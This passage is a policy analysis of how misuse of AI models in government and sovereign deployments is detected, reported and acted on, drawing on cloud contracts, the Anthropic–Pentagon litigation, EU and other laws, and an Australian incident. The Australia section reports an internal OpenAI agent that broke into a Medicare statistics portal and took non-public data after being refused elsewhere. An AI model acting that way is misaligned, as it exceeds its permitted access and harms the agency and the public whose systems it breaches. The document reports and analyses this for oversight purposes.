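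Microsoft's final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, reports that Covington's findings had not changed. Microsoft had also given the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* criticises the report because nobody had examined the contents of the military data. In May 2026 the digital rights group EFF and four other organisations had asked Microsoft to publish its findings and suspend business tied to serious abuses.

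Microsoft is strengthening its checks before it signs national security contracts, and employees can report concerns anonymously. It is also reviewing how it handles security clearances outside the United States. This could be important because an employee with a foreign clearance may learn of misuse that local law forbids them to report to head office.

### Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon have supplied cloud services to the Israeli government since 2021 under the Project Nimbus contract. Before winning the contract, Google wrote in a confidential report, obtained by The Intercept (2025), that it expected "very limited visibility" into how Israel would use its software. Google would not be allowed to restrict what the defence ministry or the security agency moved to the cloud, and the government could use the services for anything that did not break the laws that applied to it.

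A consultancy that Google hired to assess the deal recommended withholding AI tools from the Israeli military. The Intercept reported in 2022 that Google made its full set of AI tools available to Israeli state customers, including the defence ministry. After winning the contract, Google wrote in a second internal report that Israel could extend the contract for up to 23 years and that Google had limited ability to leave.

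Google also planned a team of Israeli employees with security clearances, who would receive government information they could not share with the company. Some Google employees might therefore know about misuse without being able to tell anyone who could stop it.

In October 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on leaked finance ministry documents, including a final version of Israel's Project Nimbus contract with Google and Amazon. The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink* says the contract forbids the companies from restricting Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaks their own terms. The companies also cannot suspend or withdraw Israel's access, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google, Amazon agreed to stringent unorthodox controls in Project Nimbus contract*.

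The contract also reportedly requires the company to alert Israel secretly if a foreign authority obtains Israeli data and forbids the company from disclosing this. Engadget's *Google and Amazon's Israeli cloud contracts* describes the alert as a payment to Israel whose amount identifies the foreign authority's country.

Google and Amazon's cloud businesses deny evading any legal obligations. Google told The Intercept that it had been very clear about the contract and the policies that govern it, and it has long said that Nimbus is not aimed at highly sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. The internal reports describe unclassified work for the defence ministry and the security agency Shin Bet, and a separate contract for classified work. Google did not answer questions about its involvement in the classified contract.

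Google also says that Israel must follow its Acceptable Use Policy. But when reporters asked whether the companies could ever end the service, a finance ministry lawyer replied, "According to the tender requirements, the answer is no." The full contract is not public, so outsiders can't check which account is right. If the leaked terms are accurate and Unit 8200 moved its recordings to Amazon under Nimbus, Amazon could not do what Microsoft did.

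### From cloud storage to AI models

These cases mostly concern stored files, and an AI developer could have more evidence than Microsoft did. A cloud company can store a recording without processing its contents, but a model has to process a prompt to answer it, so a classifier can also check the prompt in real time. The developer gets this evidence only if it runs the classifier or receives its results.

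Business records are less useful for detecting misuse of models. A million five-minute phone calls take up roughly 600 gigabytes as compressed audio but only about 4.5 gigabytes as transcripts. An intelligence unit that sent all those transcripts to a model would use about a billion tokens, the word fragments developers count to measure usage. A tax office summarising a million letters of similar length would use about the same number, so the developer would see heavy usage but have little reason to suspect surveillance.

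Suspending a customer's access to an AI model may also achieve less than suspending its cloud storage. Unit 8200 had to move a huge store of recordings, but a customer that keeps its own files can send its next prompt to another company's model.

A contract like the one reported for Nimbus would cause the same problem for a model as for storage. If OpenAI promised a country that it would never suspend service, it could still train its models to refuse some requests, but it could not act on any evidence of misuse it received. The published OpenAI for Countries agreements leave most such terms to later contracts, so outsiders don't know whether any government has asked for this promise.

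### Claude at the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, directly concerns AI models. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, partly through other companies. Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* quotes a Semafor report that Claude was on the screens of officials monitoring the seizure of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The officials had access to it through Amazon's top-secret cloud and the defence software company Palantir.

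*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes in unusual detail what Anthropic could see and control. Since March 2025 the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security users. Software gave the prompts risk scores but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not read the prompts or the scores. Anthropic also could not change or shut down a model after delivering it.

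Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called these two limits "purely contractual" because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. If the Pentagon had used Claude to monitor Americans, Anthropic would not have known unless someone told it.

In one case an Anthropic executive asked a software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation. In the memo that the Pentagon later used to justify excluding Anthropic, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with the company, cited this questioning as a sign of its "hostile posture". The court found no evidence about what had worried the executive, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use. Other AI companies may now hesitate to ask such questions.

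The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems.

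### Two rulings on developer influence

Hegseth acted under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech, had denied it a fair hearing, and had exceeded its powers under one of those laws.

The Pentagon first argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a battle. By the time of the ruling, it had largely dropped this argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government then relied on its claim that it could not trust Anthropic.

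On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing authorised national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

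The rulings disagree less about the technology than the results suggest. Anthropic cannot alter a copy of Claude that it has delivered, but it trains the models that replace it. At the appeals hearing in May, Katsas set aside the worry about a remote "kill switch" and pointed out that the model was still unpredictable, and the government's lawyer warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). Anthropic's best answer is that the Pentagon and the cloud companies test each new model before approving it. The California court noted that the government had not explained why these tests would miss a hidden change.

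When a developer can't monitor a system, refusals trained into the model are among the few safeguards that still work. The majority in the appeals ruling accepted that a developer's power to build in such limits is a security risk, so a developer that wants defence contracts now has a reason to weaken those refusals. A foreign government could make the same security argument more forcefully, because it has less legal power over an American developer than the Pentagon does.

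The ruling may not last. Anthropic argues that it exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 13 October, the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the full court will agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

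### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day Hegseth announced the designation, and published parts of it the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claims that the agreement has more safeguards than any earlier one for classified use, including Anthropic's. The table compares the published terms with the arrangements for Claude Gov before the dispute.

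| | Claude Gov | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | Government systems, through partner companies | Only in the cloud, not on devices in the field |
| Who runs the safeguards | Monitoring software records scores that Anthropic cannot see | OpenAI, which can update its classifiers |
| What the developer sees | No prompts or risk scores | Enough to "independently verify" its limits, according to OpenAI |
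| Developer's staff | Respond to the Pentagon's feedback and requests | Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances |
| Main limits | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | All lawful purposes, with limits on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions |
| Response to a breach | Anthropic cannot shut down a deployed model | OpenAI can end the contract |

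If OpenAI's description is accurate, it has a much better chance of noticing a breach than Anthropic had. But OpenAI does not say whether any prompts or classifier results leave the classified systems, how long anyone keeps them, or whether an employee with a clearance could tell an executive without one about a suspected breach. As with Google's planned team for Nimbus, the employees who know about a breach may not be able to act on it.

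The limits also depend heavily on the wording of the contract. The Pentagon may not use the models to direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or its own policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to these laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen the limits. On 2 March the two sides added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement.

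The ban on surveillance protects Americans, but the published clauses give people in other countries much less protection. OpenAI's red-line principles, however, forbid mass surveillance without mentioning nationality. OpenAI does not explain this difference.

Other governments may find these terms hard to copy. The Pentagon can give security clearances to American employees of an American company. A German or Emirati ministry would have to let foreigners watch its classified work, or ask OpenAI to rely on local staff whose first legal duty might be to keep the ministry's secrets.

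### The case for keeping developers out

Governments have serious reasons to refuse a developer's monitoring. A defence ministry's prompts might contain troop positions, the names of informants or the lowest offer its negotiators will accept, and a single leaked prompt could get someone killed. A log held by a foreign company would attract spies, and the company's own government might be able to demand it in secret.

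Even if alerts contain no text, their frequency can hint at what a government is doing. If a ministry that normally triggers two weapons alerts a month triggered 40 in one night, whoever received them might guess that it was preparing an operation.

The democratic argument is also strong, because voters can remove a government but not the head of an AI company. Stratechery makes this point about the Pentagon, which answers to an elected president, while nobody elected Amodei. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank that backed the government in court, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he says it cannot become part of military systems and still keep "a private veto over lawful operations". MeriTalk quotes the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, as saying that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

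The argument is stronger still for a country that buys from abroad. A foreign executive doesn't answer to that country's voters or, in practice, its courts, and may also have to obey another government, as the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June showed. A developer's reviewer who doesn't know the case may also mistake real counterterrorism work for persecution, and people could die if the developer wrongly suspends service during an attack.

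These are convincing reasons not to let a foreign company read secret traffic or switch off a system during an emergency, but less convincing reasons for a developer to accept every lawful use. A government that dislikes a supplier's conditions can choose another, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon do so.

Restricting a government to "lawful" use also gives people little protection when that government writes the laws. The union organisers in the earlier example might have broken a law that the ministry drafted to use against them. Elections give little protection to a minority that most voters dislike, and none to foreigners. Most of the Palestinians whose calls Unit 8200 reportedly recorded cannot vote in Israeli elections.

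### Courts and parliaments

If the developer can't look for misuse, institutions inside the country have to. Courts can force a government to produce documents and explain itself. The California court, for example, obtained emails between Michael and Amodei and found that, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, Michael had written "we are very close here" about a new contract. The court ruled six months after the government's first announcement.

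Anthropic knew that the government had acted against it and could afford to sue. People under secret surveillance usually don't know about it, so they have nothing to bring to a judge. Judges are also reluctant to overrule the military. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation, partly because it did not want to manage the Pentagon's choice of AI suppliers "during an active military conflict". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that two of the three judges at the May hearing questioned whether the court could legally second-guess Hegseth at all.

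Parliaments can question ministers and suppliers, as French deputies questioned Microsoft and Google. But a supplier that sees no traffic can't tell them how a ministry uses a model, and ministers may tell them very little. US law required Hegseth to explain the designation to committees of Congress. It also allowed the designation only if milder measures would not work, but his letters did not describe any that the Pentagon had considered.

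### Inspectors and journalists

Independent inspectors with security clearances could do much of the work of a developer's reviewers without sending secrets abroad. They can also ask what officials did with the model's answers, which a developer can rarely find out. They need a complete log, the power to open it without warning, and protection from dismissal by the minister they are inspecting. A ministry that chose zero data retention may have no prompts to show inspectors unless it kept its own copy.

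Inspectors also need a way to choose which requests to read. Suppose a ministry sends a million requests a month, and 1,000 of them belong to the project against the union. A random sample of 500 requests has a 39% chance of including at least one from the project (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). A sample of 3,000 raises the chance to 95%, but would take 500 hours to read at ten minutes per request. Even if inspectors found a request from the project, it might be a routine one, such as a translation, that doesn't reveal the project's purpose.

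It would be more efficient to list every team that uses the model, ask what each project is for and compare the answers with the log. The comparison would expose a project that the ministry had left off the list, if the log identified the users.

Journalists produced the decisive evidence about Unit 8200 and the leaked terms of Nimbus. They don't need a government's permission or a developer's logs, but they need sources. Employees of a cloud company may notice a suspicious contract or an unusual support request. Hardly anyone outside the government works on a disconnected system, so fewer people could talk to a reporter. Journalists also work slowly, and a government willing to persecute a union may be willing to jail them.

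### OpenAI's initiative for oversight bodies

In August 2026 OpenAI announced support for the institutions that oversee national security work. Its *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) argues that small teams with "paper-era methods" cannot review systems that operate at machine speed. OpenAI plans to spend $5 million over the next year on training, technical support and credits for its own services.

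It will also test tools that help authorised reviewers examine the records behind a government decision, including what officials asked a model, what it answered and which other software it used. The oversight bodies will control the evidence and findings, which OpenAI will not receive. With such a tool, an inspector could group a million requests by subject, much as Anthropic's Clio does, and then read only the suspicious groups.

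OpenAI also states that it does not oversee governments and should not. This is hard to reconcile with its promise that it "will not allow" its models to enable persecution. It could still enforce its own terms without judging whether a government had broken the law, but it would need evidence to do so, and the new tools will send that evidence to someone else.

OpenAI's $5 million budget is small compared with Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon, which was worth up to $200 million. If OpenAI divided the money among 20 oversight bodies, each would get $250,000, partly as credits. An inspector who used an OpenAI model to check a ministry's use of OpenAI models would also depend on the supplier under review. OpenAI says the tools will work with other companies' models where feasible, which would reduce this problem.

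OpenAI offers the support only to democratic oversight bodies. This probably rules out the United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies and the first country to join OpenAI for Countries. Even in a democracy, the tools can examine only records that the government has kept. OpenAI could supply national deployments only to governments that agree to keep complete logs and open them to an independent inspector, but it has not announced this condition.

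## Who must detect, report and act

Published laws and agreements contain little evidence that host governments or local operators have taken over detecting misuse. Developers of the most capable models have some legal duties to monitor and report, and customers accept other duties by contract, but some of the work is assigned to no one. The table separates four tasks under EU law as of December 2026.

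| Task | Who has a legal duty | Who is able to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect misuse | Developers of the most capable models, by methods they choose | Whoever holds readable traffic |
| Investigate it | The same developers, for serious incidents they know about | Whoever holds a log and may open it |
| Cut off access | Nobody in general; contracts give the power | Whoever controls the accounts |
| Tell the authorities | The same developers, for serious incidents; hosting companies, for some suspected crimes | Whoever finds out |

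An operator such as Delos may therefore have no duty to examine prompts, even though it holds all of them, while OpenAI has to monitor the model but can't see its traffic.

### What the EU asks of developers

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has extra rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" information about serious incidents (*Article 55*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya).

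This duty has applied since August 2025. In July 2026 an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed other parts of the Act but not the duties for general-purpose models, according to National Law Review. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these developers, gained its full enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

The Act defines a serious incident as one that results in death, serious harm to someone's health, a severe failure of critical infrastructure, or serious damage to property, the environment or legally protected fundamental rights. If Anthropic's classifiers stop a would-be poisoner, nobody has been harmed, so Anthropic probably does not have to report the attempt.

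Most large developers follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the relevant part, gives these deadlines for a first report:

- **Two days** for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- **Five days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack.
- **Ten days** for a death.
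- **Fifteen days** for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The deadline runs from the day the developer learns that its model was involved, directly or indirectly. The developer then sends updates on an unresolved case at least every four weeks and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It must keep its records of the incident for at least five years.

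Some events don't fit these categories. In 2026 OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki, which was neither a clear security breach nor serious harm (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). OpenAI filed a serious incident report anyway. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, suggests that the code made filing easier by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission did not say when it received the report, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed before or after the press found out.

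### Meeting the duties without seeing the traffic

As written, the code probably allows a developer to meet these duties without reading its customers' prompts. It requires monitoring after release but only gives examples of how to do it, including watching public forums, collecting reports of broken usage rules and "privacy-preserving logging". It doesn't require developers to store prompts for 30 days, as Anthropic does.

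The deadlines also favour developers that know little, because a developer that never hears of an attack can't report it late. Developers must check police and media reports and tell customers how to report an incident. Google could arguably comply for a disconnected copy of Gemini just by following the news and answering messages from customers.

The resulting reports would be poor. A final report should include the prompts and answers that led to the incident and explain which safeguards failed, but the developer has to provide this only to the best of its knowledge. Under zero data retention (ZDR), it might have nothing to provide. The code warns that such information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer learns of an incident, and calls for developers to start tracking it beforehand.

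The code may put more pressure on developers before a sale. Before releasing a model, a developer must judge that its risks are acceptable and give the AI Office a detailed justification, including the conditions under which the justification would fail. If Anthropic told the AI Office that Mythos was safe to release because the company compares requests over 30 days, it would have to explain why Mythos was also safe where it couldn't make that comparison. The code's remedies include restricting the licence and withholding the model. It isn't clear whether the AI Office will press developers on this.

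The code is stricter when a developer sells a finished product based on its own model. For example, OpenAI has to monitor its model as part of ChatGPT, but if Delos builds and runs the service, OpenAI has only the general duty to monitor the model.

### What customers and operators must do

The AI Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system in its work a "deployer". A deployer's main duties concern high-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit decisions and policing. For these uses, it will have to assign people to oversee the system, watch how the system performs, and report serious incidents to the supplier and the authorities. It will also have to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them.

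Most of these duties are not yet in force. The dates below come from Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent |
| 2 December 2027 | Most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
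| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for AI in products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for systems intended for public authorities |

Even after these dates, a ministry will not have to search its staff's prompts for misuse. The Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to watch for a system that works badly, such as a recruitment tool that rejects every applicant over 50. This duty does not cover an official who asks a working assistant for malware, and an assistant that summarises letters is usually not high-risk.

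OpenAI's clause passes legal moderation and reporting duties to zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers, but it transfers less than it seems to because the AI Act places almost no such duties on ordinary office use.

The new bans could require some checking because they cover systems that can foreseeably produce the forbidden images and lack reasonable safeguards. A real-time filter would probably be enough, so a supplier could comply without storing prompts.

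Cloud operators have even fewer duties to look for misuse. The EU's Digital Services Act forbids governments from imposing a general duty on hosting companies to monitor what their customers store. A hosting company must inform the police if it becomes aware of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Lawyers could dispute whether a prompt that the operator processes and immediately deletes counts as stored material.

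If an official used an OpenAI model on Delos to break into a large hospital's network, EU cybersecurity rules would require the hospital to report the attack, with a first warning within 24 hours. OpenAI would have five days to report to the AI Office after learning that its model was involved, but the AI Act would not clearly require the hospital, Delos or the official's agency to tell OpenAI. If nobody did, the AI Office might never receive a report.

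The reports could also go to different authorities. Since July, the AI Office has had sole authority over most AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, and it receives those companies' incident reports. National authorities generally supervise systems built by other companies. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) also separates reports about high-risk systems from reports about general-purpose models. If one campaign used both ChatGPT and a locally built assistant, each authority could therefore receive only part of the evidence.

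### Abuse logs under data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers an abuse log if someone could link its contents to a person, which is usually possible with prompts. The rules depend first on who the "controller" is, the party that decides why and how to use the data. A "processor" handles data only on the controller's instructions.

When a German hospital asks a model to summarise a patient's file, the hospital is the controller and the developer is normally its processor. But the developer keeps the abuse log to enforce its own rules, and under the GDPR, a processor that decides on its own purpose for processing data becomes a controller for that purpose.

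Contracts describe the developer's role in different ways. Anthropic was a sub-processor under Amazon Bedrock's June terms for Fable 5, but Microsoft says Anthropic handles Fable data independently in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Under the newer systems that keep logs in the customer's storage, there is a stronger case that the hospital is the controller. If it is, it would have to respond to a patient who asked for a copy of the log. If the developer still decided what the software searched for, a court might treat both the hospital and the developer as controllers.

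A controller also needs a legal ground. Three are plausible for an abuse log:

- **Legitimate interests.** A developer can argue that it needs the log to prevent serious harm. It must show that a less intrusive method would not work and that its interest outweighs the users' privacy. OpenAI's claim that it can find the same patterns without its staff reading the text may make this harder for Anthropic to show.
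- **A public task.** Public authorities can't rely on legitimate interests for their official work, so a ministry that monitors its own staff needs a basis in national or EU law.
- **A legal obligation.** This works best when a law clearly requires the data. The AI Act requires incident tracking but not the storage of everyone's prompts.

Using health data, or information about someone's religion, politics or sex life, requires a further justification beyond a legitimate interest. The AI Omnibus widened an exception that lets companies use such data to detect and correct bias in AI systems, subject to strict safeguards. Orrick's list of the main changes includes no similar exception for detecting misuse. A developer therefore has a weaker legal justification for keeping a hospital's prompts for its own purposes than for scanning them on the hospital's instructions.

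Logs may leave the EU if the Commission has decided that the receiving country protects data well enough, as it has for American companies that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. Otherwise, companies can sign standard contract clauses, but they must check whether the foreign country's laws would make the clauses ineffective. These rules also apply to a log stored in Frankfurt if a separate company in the United States can open it, because European regulators treat such remote access as a transfer.

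A European log can still help an investigation abroad, but the developer would need one legal ground to keep the text, another to let an American affiliate read it, and usually a third to give a suspect's name to a foreign police force. The Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation in summer 2026, according to White & Case.

### China, South Korea and California

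Other jurisdictions divide the work differently. The table compares the EU with three of them.

| Regime | Who has the duty | What they must report | Do they have to watch users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Developers of the most capable models | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days | They must monitor the model, by methods they choose |
| China's generative AI rules | Anyone who offers a generative AI service to the public | Illegal content and illegal use | In effect, yes |
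| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Companies responsible for models above a computing threshold | How they manage the risks | They must have a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents |
| California's frontier model law | Developers of models above a computing threshold | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No specific duty |

China comes closest to assigning all four tasks to one party. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a provider that finds a user breaking the law must warn the user, restrict the service or end it. The provider must also keep records and report the case to the authorities. These duties cover companies that offer someone else's model to the public, including through an API. A local operator that offered a downloaded copy of Qwen to the public would therefore have these duties, even though Alibaba trained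 the model.

The drawback is that Chinese law also bans much political speech, so the same channel can be used to report fraud and dissent. The rules also exempt organisations that use a model without offering it to the public, such as a ministry with an internal assistant.

South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a local representative, so the government has someone to contact when a model runs abroad. But the law focuses on how a company manages the risks of its model, and it excludes systems used only for defence or national security.

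California's law, also in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its "critical safety incidents" are extreme events, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model or a disaster that kills more than 50 people. A scam network or a stolen customer database would not normally qualify. The law also excludes lawful activity by the US federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk.

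China's rules apply directly to the local operator of a public service. The EU, Korean and Californian duties mostly remain with the company responsible for the model, even if a sovereign deployment prevents it from seeing the traffic.

### US export conditions

The United States could make misuse monitoring a condition of selling AI chips abroad, but the conditions it has made public mainly protect the chips themselves. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced processors if they met security and reporting requirements. It did not publish the full terms. Such conditions usually cover the chips' location, their physical security and who may rent them.

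Checks on who rents the chips come closest to monitoring use. They might stop a Chinese military contractor from renting a thousand GPUs in Abu Dhabi to train a model, but they wouldn't show how an approved customer uses an existing model.

Controls on model weights are newer. A January 2025 rule would have required export licences for the weights of the most advanced closed models, but that May the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the rule. The directive that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026 shows that the government can still restrict access to a model, but restricting access is different from requiring someone to monitor how the model is used.

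The Commerce Department's AI export programme began with a presidential order in July 2025. Groups of American companies propose packages that combine chips, data systems, models and applications, and the government helps promote and finance them. The order requires each package to include security measures for the models and to follow export controls. It does not require anyone to look for misuse by foreign customers, although individual deals could add that requirement.

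American negotiators might not secure such a condition, because a government that built a sovereign service to avoid American access would probably see compulsory monitoring for the US government as another form of that access.

### Australia and the Medicare portal

Australia learned in 2026 how slowly a warning can travel even when the developer holds all the evidence. The case involved an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards, not a customer. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released to parliament:

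- **19 June.** The agent fails to get non-public data from a health institute, then breaks into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieves public and non-public data.
- **12 August.** By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
- **10 September, 2.42am.** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare payments, at an address for cybersecurity tips from the public.
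- **11 September, 2.12pm.** The agency's staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox.
- **15 September.** They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability.

The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about it nine days after the email. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information.

The warning took 83 days to reach the agency, and OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 of those days. If the EU code had applied and the breach had counted as serious, the first report would have been due by 17 August, more than three weeks before the email.

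OpenAI found the breach by searching old records of its own agents. If it made the discovery in August, a log that keeps records for only 30 days would no longer have contained the evidence.

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found that OpenAI disclosed the incident too slowly and by an inadequate method. It also criticised the government's procedures, which worked for attacks by people but were not designed to recognise an incident like this one. The review recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents with fixed deadlines, including cases in which an agent misbehaves without a malicious user.

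On 10 November the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator (ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026). The regulator could impose large penalties on companies that break safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly". The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). One recommendation was to consider making it a crime to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by a company's AI model. Legislation is expected in 2027.

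These plans would help most with incidents developers can see. The review relies on the idea that developers have "the greatest visibility" of how their models behave. But OpenAI keeps no ordinary abuse log for API customers who store their data in Australia. An Australian agency that follows its government's preference for local storage could therefore leave the developer with little to report.

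Without a duty to monitor, penalties for late reports also give companies a reason not to look for misuse, because a company that finds fewer incidents has fewer deadlines to miss. The proposed crime could correct this if courts decided that reasonable steps include looking for misuse.

### National bodies and shared alerts

Several public bodies, including the EU's AI Office and California's emergency services office, already receive reports from AI companies, but these are mostly about incidents. China's authorities receive reports about individual users, under rules written for services offered to the public in China. Developers also tell governments about particular cases, as Anthropic did with the virologists' platform, but they choose when to do so.

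None of these arrangements, and none of the published agreements under OpenAI for Countries, gives a host government's independent monitor regular misuse alerts from a foreign developer. A confidential arrangement could exist, and a national security agency would have good reason not to disclose it.

The reporting of child sexual abuse material is the closest thing to a working system for sharing alerts across borders. American providers send reports to NCMEC, a private non-profit, which passes many of them to police in other countries. This works partly because countries largely agree that the material is criminal and because a reviewer can often recognise it from a single image. The Moscow purchasing manager's requests would be much harder to handle this way.

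A national body that took on this work would need access to evidence. It could receive alerts from the operator and read the underlying text under a legal procedure, without copying every prompt into a government archive. Its inspectors would have to visit disconnected systems in person. It would also need the power to order a suspension, or a fast way to reach someone who has that power.

It would also need a staffed contact point. Services Australia has a security centre that operates around the clock, yet OpenAI's email went unread for almost 36 hours in an inbox that staff checked once a day. Covering one post at all hours takes about five people, since a week has 168 hours and one person works perhaps 35.

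A country with 100,000 accounts, a tenth of the number in the earlier calculation, might have time for the human review. After the automated investigation, its reviewers would have about 19 innocent accounts and five guilty ones to examine, which is four hours' work at ten minutes each. But one case might need a virologist and the next an expert in bank fraud, and few small countries can keep such specialists on call for five cases.

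Hiring is hard even for the EU. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They warned that ordinary government recruitment would not attract enough of the best candidates, and pointed to the UK's AI Security Institute, which recruits its own specialists and pays them more than is usual in government.

Links to other countries would help with both training and detection. To catch a campaign split across ten national logs, as in the earlier example, the ten bodies would have to recognise the same customer in each log. They could, for example, use a shared secret key to turn each customer's payment details into a code, then compare the codes. This would miss an attacker who used a different card in every country, and the codes could still count as personal data under the GDPR.

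The AI Act allows some of this exchange by letting the Commission and EU countries share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a confidentiality agreement. The Commission also wants its incident reports to match the OECD's common framework where possible, which would make cases easier to compare. But that framework describes incidents after they happen, so it doesn't help a reviewer in Canada ask one in Japan about a suspicious account outside office hours.

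The body would also have to be independent of the ministries whose prompts it reads. If it belonged to the interior ministry, it would find it hard to report that ministry for using a model to search for union organisers. A parliament could appoint the body's head for a fixed term, fund the body separately and require it to publish how many alerts it received, how many accounts it examined and how often it found misuse by the state.
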